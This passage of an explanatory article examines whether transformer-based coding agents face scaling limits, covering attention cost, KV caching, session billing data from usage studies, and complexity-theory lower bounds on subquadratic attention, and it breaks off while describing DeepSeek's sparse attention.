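# Do transformer-based coding assistants face a scaling limit? Attention cost, context, memory, code representation and the path to general intelligence

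## How coding assistants work, and the case that they will hit a limit

A coding assistant uses a large language model to write, change or explain software. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models behind the leading assistants are transformers, a family of neural networks that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Programmers adopted these assistants quickly. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and Codex, cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools in their work or planned to.

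Some critics argue that the transformer design limits what coding assistants can do, and that no amount of scaling will turn them into general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Judging that claim requires knowing how a coding assistant works and which kind of assistant the critic means.

### Autocomplete, chat and agents

The earliest of these products were autocomplete tools, which propose the next few words or lines while the programmer types. Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* describes such inline assistants as seeing only the current file. Chat assistants came next. A developer describes a problem, perhaps pastes in some code, and gets text back. The developer must then apply that text by hand, as Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code points out.

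A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for searching, editing and executing code. Chat is a simple exchange between user and model, but a single request to an agent sets off a chain of model calls and tool calls, according to *CacheWise* (2026), a study of the computing load that Claude Code users generate.

Several familiar complaints apply only to the older products. An autocomplete tool with access to only one file has no information about the rest of the project, and a chat assistant cannot check whether its code runs. An agent can search the project and run the code. The complaints about attention, memory and tokens are harder to dismiss because they concern the model, and all three products use the same kind of model.

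### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short session with Claude Code. The developer types, "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh". Error 401 means that a website has refused a visitor who has not proved who they are, and the "token" here is a login credential. From here on, a token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short piece of a word or of code. The table groups the session's events. Anthropic calls its counts illustrative, and the running totals are sums of them.

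| What enters the context | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Material that loads before the developer types: instructions, project notes, saved memory, names of tools | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| The developer's request | 45 | 7,895 |
| Four files: the login code, a module it imports, the code between them and the user, the existing tests | 6,900 | 14,795 |
| Project rules that load along with those files | 670 | 15,465 |
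| Results of a search for "refreshToken" | 600 | 16,065 |
| The model's explanation of the bug | 800 | 16,865 |
| Edits to the login code and the tests, with reports from a formatting program | 1,220 | 18,085 |
| Output of the test run | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Closing summary for the developer | 400 | 19,685 |

The developer's words make up 45 of nearly 20,000 tokens. Most of the rest comes from the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what enters the context. At the start, the harness joins its instructions, the project notes and the request into one long text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of how OpenAI's tool works, explains that software then translates this text into tokens, which at this stage are just integers that index into the model's vocabulary.

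The model turns each integer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of computation. Attention is the operation in those layers that lets one token draw on others. From each token's vector a layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the query of i and multiplies it with the key of every token j up to and including i:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

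Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i receives the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. In the bug fix, this lets a call to refreshToken in the test file draw on the lines that define the function, thousands of tokens earlier. Full attention compares every token with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length.

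Before generating any output, the model processes all 7,895 tokens of the opening input. This stage is called prefill, and the hardware can work on many tokens at once. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything before it. Tokens never attend to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change. The server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

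The model's first output is a request to read the file with the login code. The model cannot open files itself, so the harness opens the file, appends its 2,400 tokens to the context and calls the model again with the longer text. One model call together with its tool calls is a step. After three more files and the search, the context holds enough for the model to locate the fault, which is that the program invalidates the old credential too early. The model requests an edit to the code and another that adds a test, and then requests a run of the test suite. According to Bolin, the loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

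Every step sends the whole history through the model again. If each tool call takes a separate step, the bug fix needs nine model calls, and their inputs add up to about 130,000 tokens, even though the context never reaches 20,000. Prefix caching avoids much of this repeated work. If the new text begins with an exact copy of the old text, the server can reuse the KV cache and run prefill only on what is new. Bolin recalls a Codex bug that lost the cache just by listing some tools in an inconsistent order.

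The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both input and output. Anthropic's simulation assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, so this repair uses about a tenth of it. Real sessions run much longer. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, each a series of steps that share a context. In the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. On average, a request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but the median request needed just two tool calls, so a minority of very long jobs raises the average. The sample is also specialized, since the researchers recorded their own daily use of the tools, much of it for building and testing computer systems.

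When a session comes close to the context limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary and carries on, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks. It drops the full tool outputs, including the exact text of files the model had read. Zhu and colleagues looked for compaction by searching their data for sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens near a session's peak, and found it in 9.7% of sessions. The rate was 4.5% for Claude Code and 18.4% for Codex, which they attribute to Codex's shorter context. So a minority of sessions needed compaction, at least among these users, but the figures don't measure how many users had already split their work into smaller pieces to avoid it.

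When a session ends, the model loses its context. The next session carries over only what the developer or the model has written into files that the harness loads at the start. For the model's own notes, Anthropic gives a limit of 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

### The sceptical argument in five premises

Embedded AI's podcast episode *LLM Coding Assistants* presents the popular form of the objection. It cites critics' view that transformers have quadratic attention costs, lack persistent memory and process code as flat streams of tokens, and discusses whether these faults rule them out as a path to general intelligence. The full argument, set out below, includes two further steps that this conclusion needs but that usually go unstated.

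1. The cost of attention limits how much code a model can consider. *Reply:* cheaper forms of attention exist, and an agent that can search has no need to read a whole code base at once.
2. Nothing that a model learns in a session persists. *Reply:* the harness can save notes to files and load them the next time.
3. Flat tokens hide the structure of programs. *Reply:* a model can work out structure from flat text, and compilers and test runs report on it directly.
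4. Nobody can repair these faults within the present design. *Reply:* engineers have been changing the attention, the memory and the tools while keeping the transformer.
5. General intelligence requires what is missing. *Reply:* a system may get the same result by another route, much as a person with good files can manage with a poor memory.

If all five claims hold, tools of this kind cannot lead to general intelligence. But the sceptic needs only one fault, provided that it cannot be fixed and that general intelligence requires what is missing. Showing that attention now takes little compute therefore answers only part of the case, because the objection about memory remains. Conversely, all three faults could be real and serious today and the conclusion would still not follow, because engineers might be able to fix them. Most of the dispute is about whether the faults are permanent and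 whether they matter for general intelligence. Measurements of current products are relevant to both questions but cannot settle either on their own.

Much also depends on what "the present design" includes. If it means only the transformer, whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) don't change during use, the premise about memory is true almost by definition, but it describes a component and not the product developers use. If the design also includes the harness, the premise is false as worded, because notes persist between sessions. A sceptic will answer that reading old notes is a poor substitute for having learned something.

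That answer has some force. ezyang (2026), who writes a programming blog, asks how a newly hired senior engineer would respond to a request for help with a project. Before starting to code, the engineer would review code, read documentation, talk to colleagues, watch how others deal with emergencies and take on small starter tasks. An assistant might ask a question or two about the task, but the user would find it odd if it then asked about the priorities of the whole organisation. ezyang then considers whether prompting is enough, with a smart model inferring the rest from sufficient written background. That would work if the newcomer gains only information in those first weeks, because information can be written down. If the newcomer also gains skill that comes only with practice, longer notes will not supply it, and the premise about memory still stands, in a stronger form than the one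 in the list.

### A limit on cost, on ability or on the approach

People on both sides use the word "limit" for claims that need different evidence. For example, an agent might have to find a bug like the one above in a company's code base of many millions of tokens. A limit on resources means the agent could find the bug, but the search would take too much money or time. A limit on ability means today's agents fail even with a generous budget. A limit on the approach means no agent built around a transformer will ever find the bug, however its makers change the model and the harness.

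Lower prices can remove a limit on cost, but they are not evidence for or against a limit on ability or on the approach. One reliable success disproves a claimed limit on ability. A failure by this year's model cannot establish a limit on the approach, because that claim also covers systems nobody has built yet. Establishing it requires an argument for why every variant would fail in the same place.

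*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a forum post, deliberately caricatures the usual debate, with weak arguments on both sides. An enthusiast claims that language models will lead to general intelligence, and cites rising graphs, correct answers to hard questions and paying customers, which are evidence of present ability and demand. A sceptic replies that memorised patterns are not the path to general intelligence, and offers as proof a task that the sceptic says language models will never solve. Told that they have solved it, the sceptic names another task and adds that further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. The sceptic's argument has moved from how the models work to what they can do, and then to how much scaling them would cost.

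Real examples are milder but have the same ambiguity. *Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, a post from the code editor maker Zed, claims less than its title, which sounds like a verdict on the whole approach. It reports that models are bad at noticing what is missing from their context, give too much weight to recent text and invent details, so that beyond a certain complexity they cannot "for now" understand what is going on. It calls these problems "hopefully not insurmountable". Ives's *My mental model for AI coding capability* describes a wall that developers hit as a quickly built app grows, when the model can no longer add the next feature in one attempt and wrongly reports bugs as fixed. Both posts describe limits at the time of writing, and a newer model or a better harness could remove either limit without bearing on the question of general intelligence.

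The three limits are partly connected. If cost grows faster than the amount of code, then at some size nobody will pay for the agent to do the job, so in practice it can't. If many generations of models kept failing at the same kind of task despite ever larger budgets, that would also be evidence of a flaw in the approach. But an approach that can't lead to general intelligence could still produce cheap tools that fix nearly every bug they are given.

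## What attention costs, from one prompt to a whole coding session

The sceptic's first premise is that attention's resource demands limit how much code a model can consider. The usual argument is that attention is quadratic, so ten times as much code requires a hundred times the resources. But people use "quadratic" for three different quantities: the computation a model does on one prompt, the memory it needs while doing so, and the bill for a session in which the agent resends its growing history to the model at every step. Each grows for a different reason, and engineers have been more successful at limiting some than others.

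### Computing one prompt

A model with N parameters, or weights, applies every parameter to every token in a prompt. Each application takes one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs 2N operations per token, or 2Nn for a prompt of n tokens.

Attention adds work that grows with the number of pairs of tokens. A layer runs attention in several parallel units called heads, and d here stands for their combined width, the total length of a token's query vectors in that layer. Comparing one query with one key takes about 2d operations, and adding the matching value to the result takes another 2d. Tokens attend only to what came before them, so a prompt contains about n²/2 pairs. Over L layers the attention work comes to 4d × L × n²/2, which gives a total of

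compute ≈ 2Nn + 2Ldn²

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the same estimate for a single token, 2N + 2Lnd. They trained models on contexts of 1,024 tokens, where the attention term was so small that they left it out of their estimate of training compute.

The two terms are equal when n = N/(Ld), which is about 107,000 tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. On shorter prompts, the parameter term accounts for most of the operations, and the total grows roughly in proportion to length. On longer prompts, the attention term is larger, and it grows with the square of the length. The table applies the formula to this model, in quadrillions (thousands of trillions) of operations.

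| Prompt length in tokens | Parameter term | Attention term | Total | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.14 | |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 10.8 times |
| 100,000 | 14 | 13 | 27 | 17.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,311 | 1,451 | 53.5 times |
| 10,000,000 | 1,400 | 131,072 | 132,472 | 91.3 times |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the computation by about 18, and going from 100,000 to a million multiplies it by about 53. The popular claim of a hundredfold increase is therefore far too high at the lengths that coding agents mostly use. The factor gets close to a hundred only when someone gives the model a code base of many millions of tokens in one piece, which would take a great deal of computation with full attention.

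*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, reaches a similar view with a slightly different count. By its rule of thumb, attention dominates once the context is more than eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. This threshold is lower than 107,000 mainly because the rule includes every pair of tokens, even the half that a backward-looking model can skip. The chapter concludes that for large models the quadratic term is not a huge obstacle to training on longer contexts. Smaller models reach the threshold at shorter contexts, around 32,000 tokens for one with 27 billion parameters.

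Many recent models also reach this point sooner than their size suggests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N in the formula counts only the parameters each token uses. If the model in the table used only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, with the same layers and width, the terms would be equal at about 61,000 tokens. This design greatly reduces the computation for short prompts but doesn't reduce the computation for attention, so attention makes up a larger share of the total.

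All of these figures are for a prompt that the model processes from scratch, which seldom happens in a coding agent. With prefix caching, the model computes only the new tokens, though each of them still attends to the whole history. Zhu and colleagues recorded medians of about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones per step. For a step with those figures, the model above needs about 0.4 quadrillion operations to process the input, compared with 36 quadrillion without the cache, which is about 90 times as many. The computation for such a step grows only in proportion to the length of the history.

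### Memory for the cache and for the scores

Caching saves computation by using memory. For every token, the server stores one key and one value in each layer, so the size of the KV cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

KV heads are the heads that have their own keys and values. Designers often let several query heads share one set to keep the cache small. If the example model has 8 KV heads of size 128 and stores each number in 16 bits (2 bytes), each token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes. Without sharing, the model would have 64 KV heads and need about 2.6 megabytes per token.

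A history of 119,000 tokens then fills 39 gigabytes. A million tokens fill 328 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's parameters at the same precision. This much memory is hard for a server with many users to handle, but memory use grows in proportion to the length of the history, not its square.

The quadratic memory came from the simplest form of attention, which stores the score of every query against every key before applying the softmax. For 100,000 tokens, that is a table of 10 billion scores per head, or 20 gigabytes at 16 bits. With 64 heads, a single layer would need about 1.3 terabytes. No graphics processor has that much memory, so the table would put a hard limit on context length if it were unavoidable.

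It turned out to be avoidable, an observation that How To Scale Your Model credits to Rabe and colleagues (2021) and to the FlashAttention paper by Dao and colleagues (2022). FlashAttention processes the keys and values in blocks. For each query it keeps only the largest score so far, a running sum of exponentials (the softmax denominator) and a running weighted sum of the values. When a new block contains a larger score, the program scales the old sums down to match.

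Suppose a query scores 2 and 1 against the keys in one block, and 3 against the only key in the next. After the first block, the largest score is 2 and the sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹, about 1.37. The second block raises the largest score to 3. The program multiplies the old sum by e²⁻³ to get about 0.50, then adds e⁰ for the new key, for a total of about 1.50. Processing all three scores together gives the same total. The program corrects the weighted sum of values in the same way, so the result is exact and it can discard each block of scores after using it.

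FlashAttention removes the quadratic memory but not the quadratic computation, because the model still has to compare every query with every key. Removing the quadratic computation as well requires skipping some of the comparisons or replacing attention, which the next section covers.

To write each token during decoding, the model has to load the session's entire KV cache, which is 39 gigabytes in the example. It does little arithmetic on what it loads, so How To Scale Your Model treats decoding as limited by memory speed rather than computing power. Agents do write more slowly as their sessions grow, but only modestly. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex wrote about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input and about 55 with 185,000, a quarter slower with a context fifteen times as long. The wait before it started writing rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. Claude's overall speed,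 which includes that wait, stayed between 50 and 54 tokens per second over most of its range and fell to about 43 near 740,000 tokens. Speeds varied widely at every length, and the researchers suspect that scheduling and differences between model versions also contributed.

### The bill for a session

Suppose that each step of a session adds a tokens to the context. Step number t then sends about a × t tokens to the model, and T steps together send about

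a + 2a + 3a + … + Ta ≈ aT²/2

This quadratic growth comes from the agent's loop, not from attention itself. Even if attention compute were proportional to length, an agent that reprocessed its whole history at each step would do total work that grew quadratically with the number of steps. Prefix caching makes each re-reading much cheaper, but the provider still charges for it, so the bill still grows quadratically, with a smaller coefficient.

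Zhu and colleagues list the prices that applied in June 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of ordinary input, $6.25 for input that it also wrote to the cache for five minutes, $0.50 for input read from the cache and $25 for output. At these prices, a session of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, 300 of them written by the model, costs $6.95. (In the recorded sessions, contexts grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens in an average step.) By the end the context holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has re-read 9.9 million from the cache, which costs $4.95. Writing the 200,000 tokens to the cache costs $1.25, and the 30,000 output tokens cost $0.75.

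The next table covers a longer session and compares three ways of running it. With compaction, the harness replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary every 50 steps, and the price includes writing the summaries.

| Steps | Final context without compaction | No caching | Caching | Caching and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | $51.25 | $6.95 | $5.06 |
| 200 | 400,000 | $202.50 | $23.90 | $10.73 |
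| 400 | 800,000 | $805.00 | $87.80 | $22.08 |

Caching cuts the bill by a factor of seven to nine, but twice the steps still cost more than three times as much. With compaction, twice the steps cost about twice as much. If the harness compacts the context to a summary of s tokens after every k steps, the context grows from s to s + ak tokens between compactions, and an average step re-reads about s + ak/2 tokens however long the session lasts. The total for T steps is therefore T × (s + ak/2). This calculation doesn't account for whether the agent still works as well from a summary, which a later section covers.

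exe.dev, a company that makes a coding agent called Shelley, published an analysis of what its own conversations cost. One of them, in which the agent built an ordinary feature, cost $12.93. Cache reads made up half of the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% at the end. The company then drew cost curves for 250 randomly chosen conversations and found that they varied widely. Some had read a lot of code, others had written a lot, and in others the user had been away for so long that the cache had expired.

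The analysis also shows that the cost of cache reads depends on the number of tokens times the number of model calls, not simply on the square of the conversation's length. At the prices above, an agent that reaches 100,000 tokens in 50 calls, adding 2,000 tokens each time, spends about $1.20 on cache reads, while one that takes 200 calls of 500 tokens each spends about $5.

An agent can therefore save money by taking fewer, larger steps. exe.dev criticises agents, including its own, that refuse to return a large file in one piece, because the model will read the whole file anyway, in five calls instead of one. The company also suggests handing searches to separate model calls outside the main context and starting new conversations more often. But it warns that an agent that makes fewer calls gets less of the tool feedback that keeps it on course.

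### What 43 developers' sessions cost

Zhu and colleagues offer the broadest measurements of how these costs add up in practice. Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session on the developer's computer. The researchers collected these logs from September 2025 to June 2026 and converted them into a table with one row per step, recording token counts, times and tool calls. They removed the text to protect privacy. The table covers 357,161 steps by 23 models, which would have cost about $40,400 at list prices.

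The cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens for these agents. Re-reading those tokens accounted for 59.5% of the cost because there were so many of them. New input, including the charges for writing it to the cache, made up 29.2%, and output only 11.2%.

Cache reads make up an even larger share of the cost of a typical step, about 85%. At Opus prices, the median step costs about 6 cents for cache reads and half a cent each for new input and output. The overall share is lower because in a few steps the cache failed and the model had to process a long history again at full price. Fewer than a tenth of steps added at least 10,000 new input tokens, but those steps accounted for more than 70% of all new input tokens.

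Most of these failures had a simple cause, which was that the developer had stopped to read or think. When a step followed directly on a tool result, the cache supplied 97.5% of the input. When it followed a message from the user, the share was 84.4%. *TokTier* (2026), a study of how servers turn agents' text into tokens, went through the released data again, reproduced the totals and worked out how the cached share falls with the length of the preceding pause:

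| Pause before the step | Average share of input from the cache |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 96% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 93% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 58% |
| Over an hour | 17% |

A developer who returns from lunch to an Opus session with 119,000 tokens may therefore pay about 74 cents for the next step's history instead of 6. Across the whole data set, only 19% of the input processed as new was actually new. The models had already processed the rest. Providers could avoid much of this reprocessing by keeping caches longer, but storage costs money too. In an idealised simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that keeping caches for an hour instead of a minute would raise the share of cached input from 85.4% to 98.6% but require about seven times as much storage for idle sessions. Users would have saved at most 12.8% of the total cost if caches had survived every pause.

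Costs were spread unequally across sessions. The mean session cost $9.70 but the median only $0.61, and the most expensive 1% cost more than $178 each. The median session consisted of a single request, so quadratic growth made no practical difference to most sessions. A small number of very long sessions accounted for most of the total cost.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to other developers. The researchers recorded their own work, and people who leave agents running for hours on experiments may have unusually long sessions. The costs are also calculated from list prices rather than actual bills, and many developers pay a flat subscription. The logs contain only what reached the user's computer, so the researchers had to infer how the providers' caches behave. The re-analysis in *TokTier* confirms that the sums are right, but it uses data from the same 43 people. *CacheWise*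 uses data from a separate set of Claude Code users and found a similar imbalance. Without a cache, the model would process about 21 times as much input per token of output for their requests as for chatbot requests. However, Zhu and colleagues describe *CacheWise* as a companion to their own study, so it may not be fully independent.

### One developer, 15 billion tokens

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides a separate check. All three work at Pegatron, an electronics manufacturer in Taiwan, and the study follows only Peng, the first author, as he works on one production code base. For 28 days he used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For the next 28 he used Opencode, an open-source agent, with the open models GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on the company's own hardware.

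The Claude period used 15.3 billion input tokens and cost $8,785 at list prices. Of that, $7,601 was for cache reads, $675 for cache writes, $504 for output and $5 for ordinary input. Without caching, the same tokens would have cost $77,059. The table compares the averages with those from the larger study. The per-step figures are the published totals divided by the number of steps.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues, Claude period |
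|---|---|---|
| Developers | 43 | 1 |
| Steps | 357,161 | 31,901 |
| Average input per step | 154,000 tokens | 480,000 tokens |
| Input from the cache | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Cache reads as a share of cost | 59.5% | 86.5% |
| Average cost per step | $0.11 | $0.28 |

Both studies find that re-reading costs more than everything else combined. The Pegatron developer's contexts were about three times as long as those in the other study, and cache reads made up a larger share of his bill, as expected from the arithmetic. His agents also ran around the clock, often unattended, which probably explains why the cache so rarely expired. His bill reflects heavy use of a million-token window and shouldn't be taken as typical.

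The cost of the period on local hardware depends on how usage is counted. Peng and colleagues put it at $2,560 for shared use of four processors in the company's cluster over the hours of a normal working month, or $10,752 for reserving them day and night. The shared option cost far less than Claude in total but about five times as much per token, $2.83 per million against $0.57, because Claude Code had processed about 17 times as many tokens. Yet the two produced similar amounts of code, roughly 76,000 inserted lines with Claude and 80,000 with the local models, so a low price per token is a poor guide to the price of finished work.

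The results also differed in quality. With the local setup, 74.9% of the developer's code changes were repairs, compared with 45.9% with Claude. After adding running costs and the developer's repair time, the researchers still found the shared hardware 40.1% cheaper than Claude, and the reserved hardware 43.8% more expensive. But the model, agent, numerical precision and order of the two periods all differed at once, and the developer knew what the study was testing, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the extra repairs. The breakdown of the Claude bill is more reliable because it is based on logged token counts and published prices.

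High cache rates also depend on all the software between the agent and the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on open models, ran the same job on the same model with several agents. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The server took 92 to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but only 2 to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's cache rate, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20, so failed caching raised its cost about ninefold, and its larger number of tokens accounts for the rest of the difference. Claude Code was probably not the only cause, since an earlier investigation traced a similar failure to a gateway that translated its requests into another format. The comparison covers only three runs of Claude Code on one service, but it shows that a fault in the software between the agent and the model can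 raise the cost more than the choice of agent does.

### Do cache prices reflect what providers pay?

If cache reads make up most of the bill, the bill is evidence of a technical limit only to the extent that the price of a read reflects the provider's cost. The price list gives some reason to doubt this. For every Claude and GPT model in the June 2026 snapshot, large or small, a cache read is priced at exactly a tenth of ordinary input. Actual costs are unlikely to follow such a uniform ratio. A provider has to store the cache between steps, load it and run attention over it for each new token, so its costs depend on the model's design, how long the user pauses and how much the model writes. The price accounts for none of these, except that the cache expires if the user pauses too long.

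The blog post *Watch out for cache read costs* argues that the charge for cache reads is mostly profit. Its example is a session on Claude Opus 5 that starts at 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 in each of 100 turns. The session costs $21.34, including $16.31 for cache reads. At two minutes a turn, it lasts about 3.3 hours, with an average context of 330,000 tokens. The post assumes that each token takes up 30 kilobytes of cache, so the average context takes up about 10 gigabytes. The user therefore pays around 50 cents per gigabyte per hour for cache reads, while Amazon rents out ordinary computer memory for less than one cent per gigabyte per hour.

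That comparison favors the argument, as the post partly concedes. A provider also needs fast, expensive networks to move each cache to the right processor, and during a step the cache has to sit in the processor's own memory, which costs far more than ordinary memory. The figures in Peng and colleagues allow a stricter test. They price four Blackwell processors, with about 750 gigabytes of memory in total, at $16 an hour, or about 2 cents per gigabyte per hour, including computing power. Keeping 10 gigabytes there for the entire session would cost about 70 cents, still a small fraction of $16.31.

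However, the size of the cache matters more than the type of memory. Anthropic doesn't publish the design of its models, so the 30 kilobytes are a guess. With the 328 kilobytes derived earlier for a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the same session would fill 108 gigabytes and cost nearly $8 on the Blackwell processors, about half what the user pays. That estimate is probably too high for the storage itself, because a provider can move the cache to cheaper memory between steps, but it leaves out idle capacity and staff. The evidence suggests that cache reads sell for well above their cost, but it doesn't show by how much.

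Prices for long prompts are also a poor guide to the underlying computation. According to *Watch out for cache read costs*, OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol and raises the output price by half for any call with more than 272,000 input tokens. This is why the same 100 turns cost $36.20 on Sol, although a 20-turn version was slightly cheaper than on Opus 5. Anthropic charges the same rate per token at every length. With full attention, the 70-billion-parameter model would do nearly nine times as much computation per token on a fresh prompt of 900,000 tokens as on one of 9,000. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models use a method that needs less computation than full attention or whether its revenue from short prompts helps to pay for the long ones.

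Competition may bring the charge down. The post puts the same 100-turn session at $0.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Flash, though that model may not do the work as well. DeepSeek's compressed attention fits a million tokens of cache into about 5 gigabytes, roughly a sixty-fifth of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs, and the company sells cache reads for V4-Flash at a tenth of what other providers charge. Even on V4-Flash, cache reads grew from 18% of the bill after 20 turns to 48% after 100, because the agent still re-reads its history.

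## Cheaper forms of attention and what they give up

FlashAttention still requires quadratic computation, which designers can reduce in two main ways. In sparse attention, each token uses only a selected subset of earlier tokens. Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to sequence length. Both methods change what the model computes, and computer scientists have proved that, if a widely used conjecture is true, some loss of ability is unavoidable.

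### What the proofs rule out

The conjecture is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most k of the variables. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which the problem takes at least on the order of 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If this is true, no method is much faster than trying every assignment once the conditions are long enough. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and a proof would also settle the most famous open problem in the field by showing that P does not equal NP.

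A standard argument turns the puzzle into a search for a pair of vectors. It splits the variables into two halves and lists every assignment of each half, so 40 variables give two lists of about a million entries each. Each entry gets a vector with a 1 for every condition it leaves unmet and a 0 for every other condition. A solution combines one entry from each list whose vectors never have a 1 in the same place, so their inner product is zero. Checking all pairs takes about a trillion steps, as many as trying all 2⁴⁰ assignments. If someone could search N such vectors in N^1.9 steps, a puzzle with n variables would take only about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, and the hypothesis would be false.

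Attention also compares vectors in pairs by their inner products. Alman and Yu prove that one attention unit, with small networks before and after it, can detect whether any pair has an inner product of zero. A truly subquadratic algorithm for attention, one whose number of steps grows like n^(2−c) for some fixed c above zero, would therefore give a truly subquadratic algorithm for the puzzle.

Approximation doesn't remove the problem. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how fast an algorithm can compute attention over n tokens if every output may have a small error. The answer depends on the head size d (the length of each head's query and key vectors) and on how large the numbers in those vectors can be. The table gives their results when the numbers can be as large as some power of n, leaving out factors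 that grow very slowly.

| Head size d | Best known method | What the proofs rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | about n^(2−1/d) steps | fewer than about n steps |
| Grows with log n, or even far more slowly | about n² steps | any truly subquadratic method |
| Grows as a power of n | multiplying an n × d matrix by a d × n one | anything substantially faster |

The last row relies on a related hypothesis about the same search for pairs. Real models have a fixed head size, as in the first row, but that row's method would save them little work. It takes about n^1.5 steps with a head size of 2, but with a head size of 128 the exponent is 2 − 1/128. At a million tokens, that saves about a tenth of the work, which the omitted factors would probably cancel out. Nobody has proved that a model with fixed heads of size 128 needs quadratic time, but a much better method would also beat the best known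 algorithms for finding the largest inner product between two sets of vectors, a problem that researchers have studied since the 1980s.

The size of the numbers controls how sharply attention can focus. When all the numbers are small, the scores are nearly equal, so the softmax gives every token a similar weight and the output is close to a plain average, which takes little compute to approximate. Gupta and colleagues credit Alman and Song with finding the threshold for head sizes that grow with log n. Attention takes nearly linear time if the numbers stay well below √log n, and nearly quadratic time otherwise. A model that has to single out one function definition among thousands of lines needs sharp weights, so it falls in the nearly quadratic case.

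A model with 80 layers of 64 heads each has 5,120 heads. Earlier proofs left open the possibility that some shortcut could compute all of them in little more time than one head takes. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) rule this out under the same hypothesis. They show that L layers of H heads need about L × H × n² steps, roughly as many as computing each head separately.

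These results concern faster ways to compute ordinary attention, but a designer might replace it with something else. Alman and Yu therefore study which tasks any subquadratic method can perform. One task is to find the two most similar documents among n, each represented by a list of the keywords it contains. They prove that no truly subquadratic method, including any future model design, can do this on all large inputs, even approximately. A single attention unit, by contrast, can detect whether any pair exceeds a given level of similarity.

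### What the proofs leave open

Finding duplicated code in a large project is a similar task, so the result is somewhat relevant to programming. But the proofs concern the hardest possible inputs, so a method could fail on specially constructed documents and still work on every existing code base. Code also has structure that a faster method can exploit. For example, a function call usually depends on only a few definitions and repeats their names exactly. Alman and Yu acknowledge that shortcuts can work on structured data, but add that such methods have often reduced accuracy or lost their advantage on large inputs.

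The proofs also allow savings by any constant factor, because they only concern how compute grows with the number of tokens. A model that does a hundredth of the usual work for each pair of tokens is still quadratic, but it can read a million tokens with the attention compute usually needed for 100,000, which is a very large saving for a coding agent.

An agent can also do the quadratic work outside the model, where it takes less compute. To find duplicates among 10,000 functions, for example, it can write a short program that compares all 50 million pairs. The program still takes quadratic time, but it runs on an ordinary processor, and the model reads only the result.

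The proof by Saha and colleagues uses a transformer whose weights encode a hard puzzle, with a different piece in each head. It rules out a general method for computing any transformer much faster once its weights are fixed, but it doesn't show that every useful model needs thousands of independent heads. A designer who trains a new model can make the layers share work from the start.

### How DeepSeek's models select what to attend to

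DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' designs and weights, has developed three versions of sparse attention. It introduced the basic method with its V3.2 model in 2025. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how the method works and how the company extended it.

A small component called an indexer runs alongside the main attention. For the current token t, it computes several short queries q_h and compares each with one short key k_s for every earlier position s:

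score(t, s) = sum over h of w_h × max(0, q_h · k_s)

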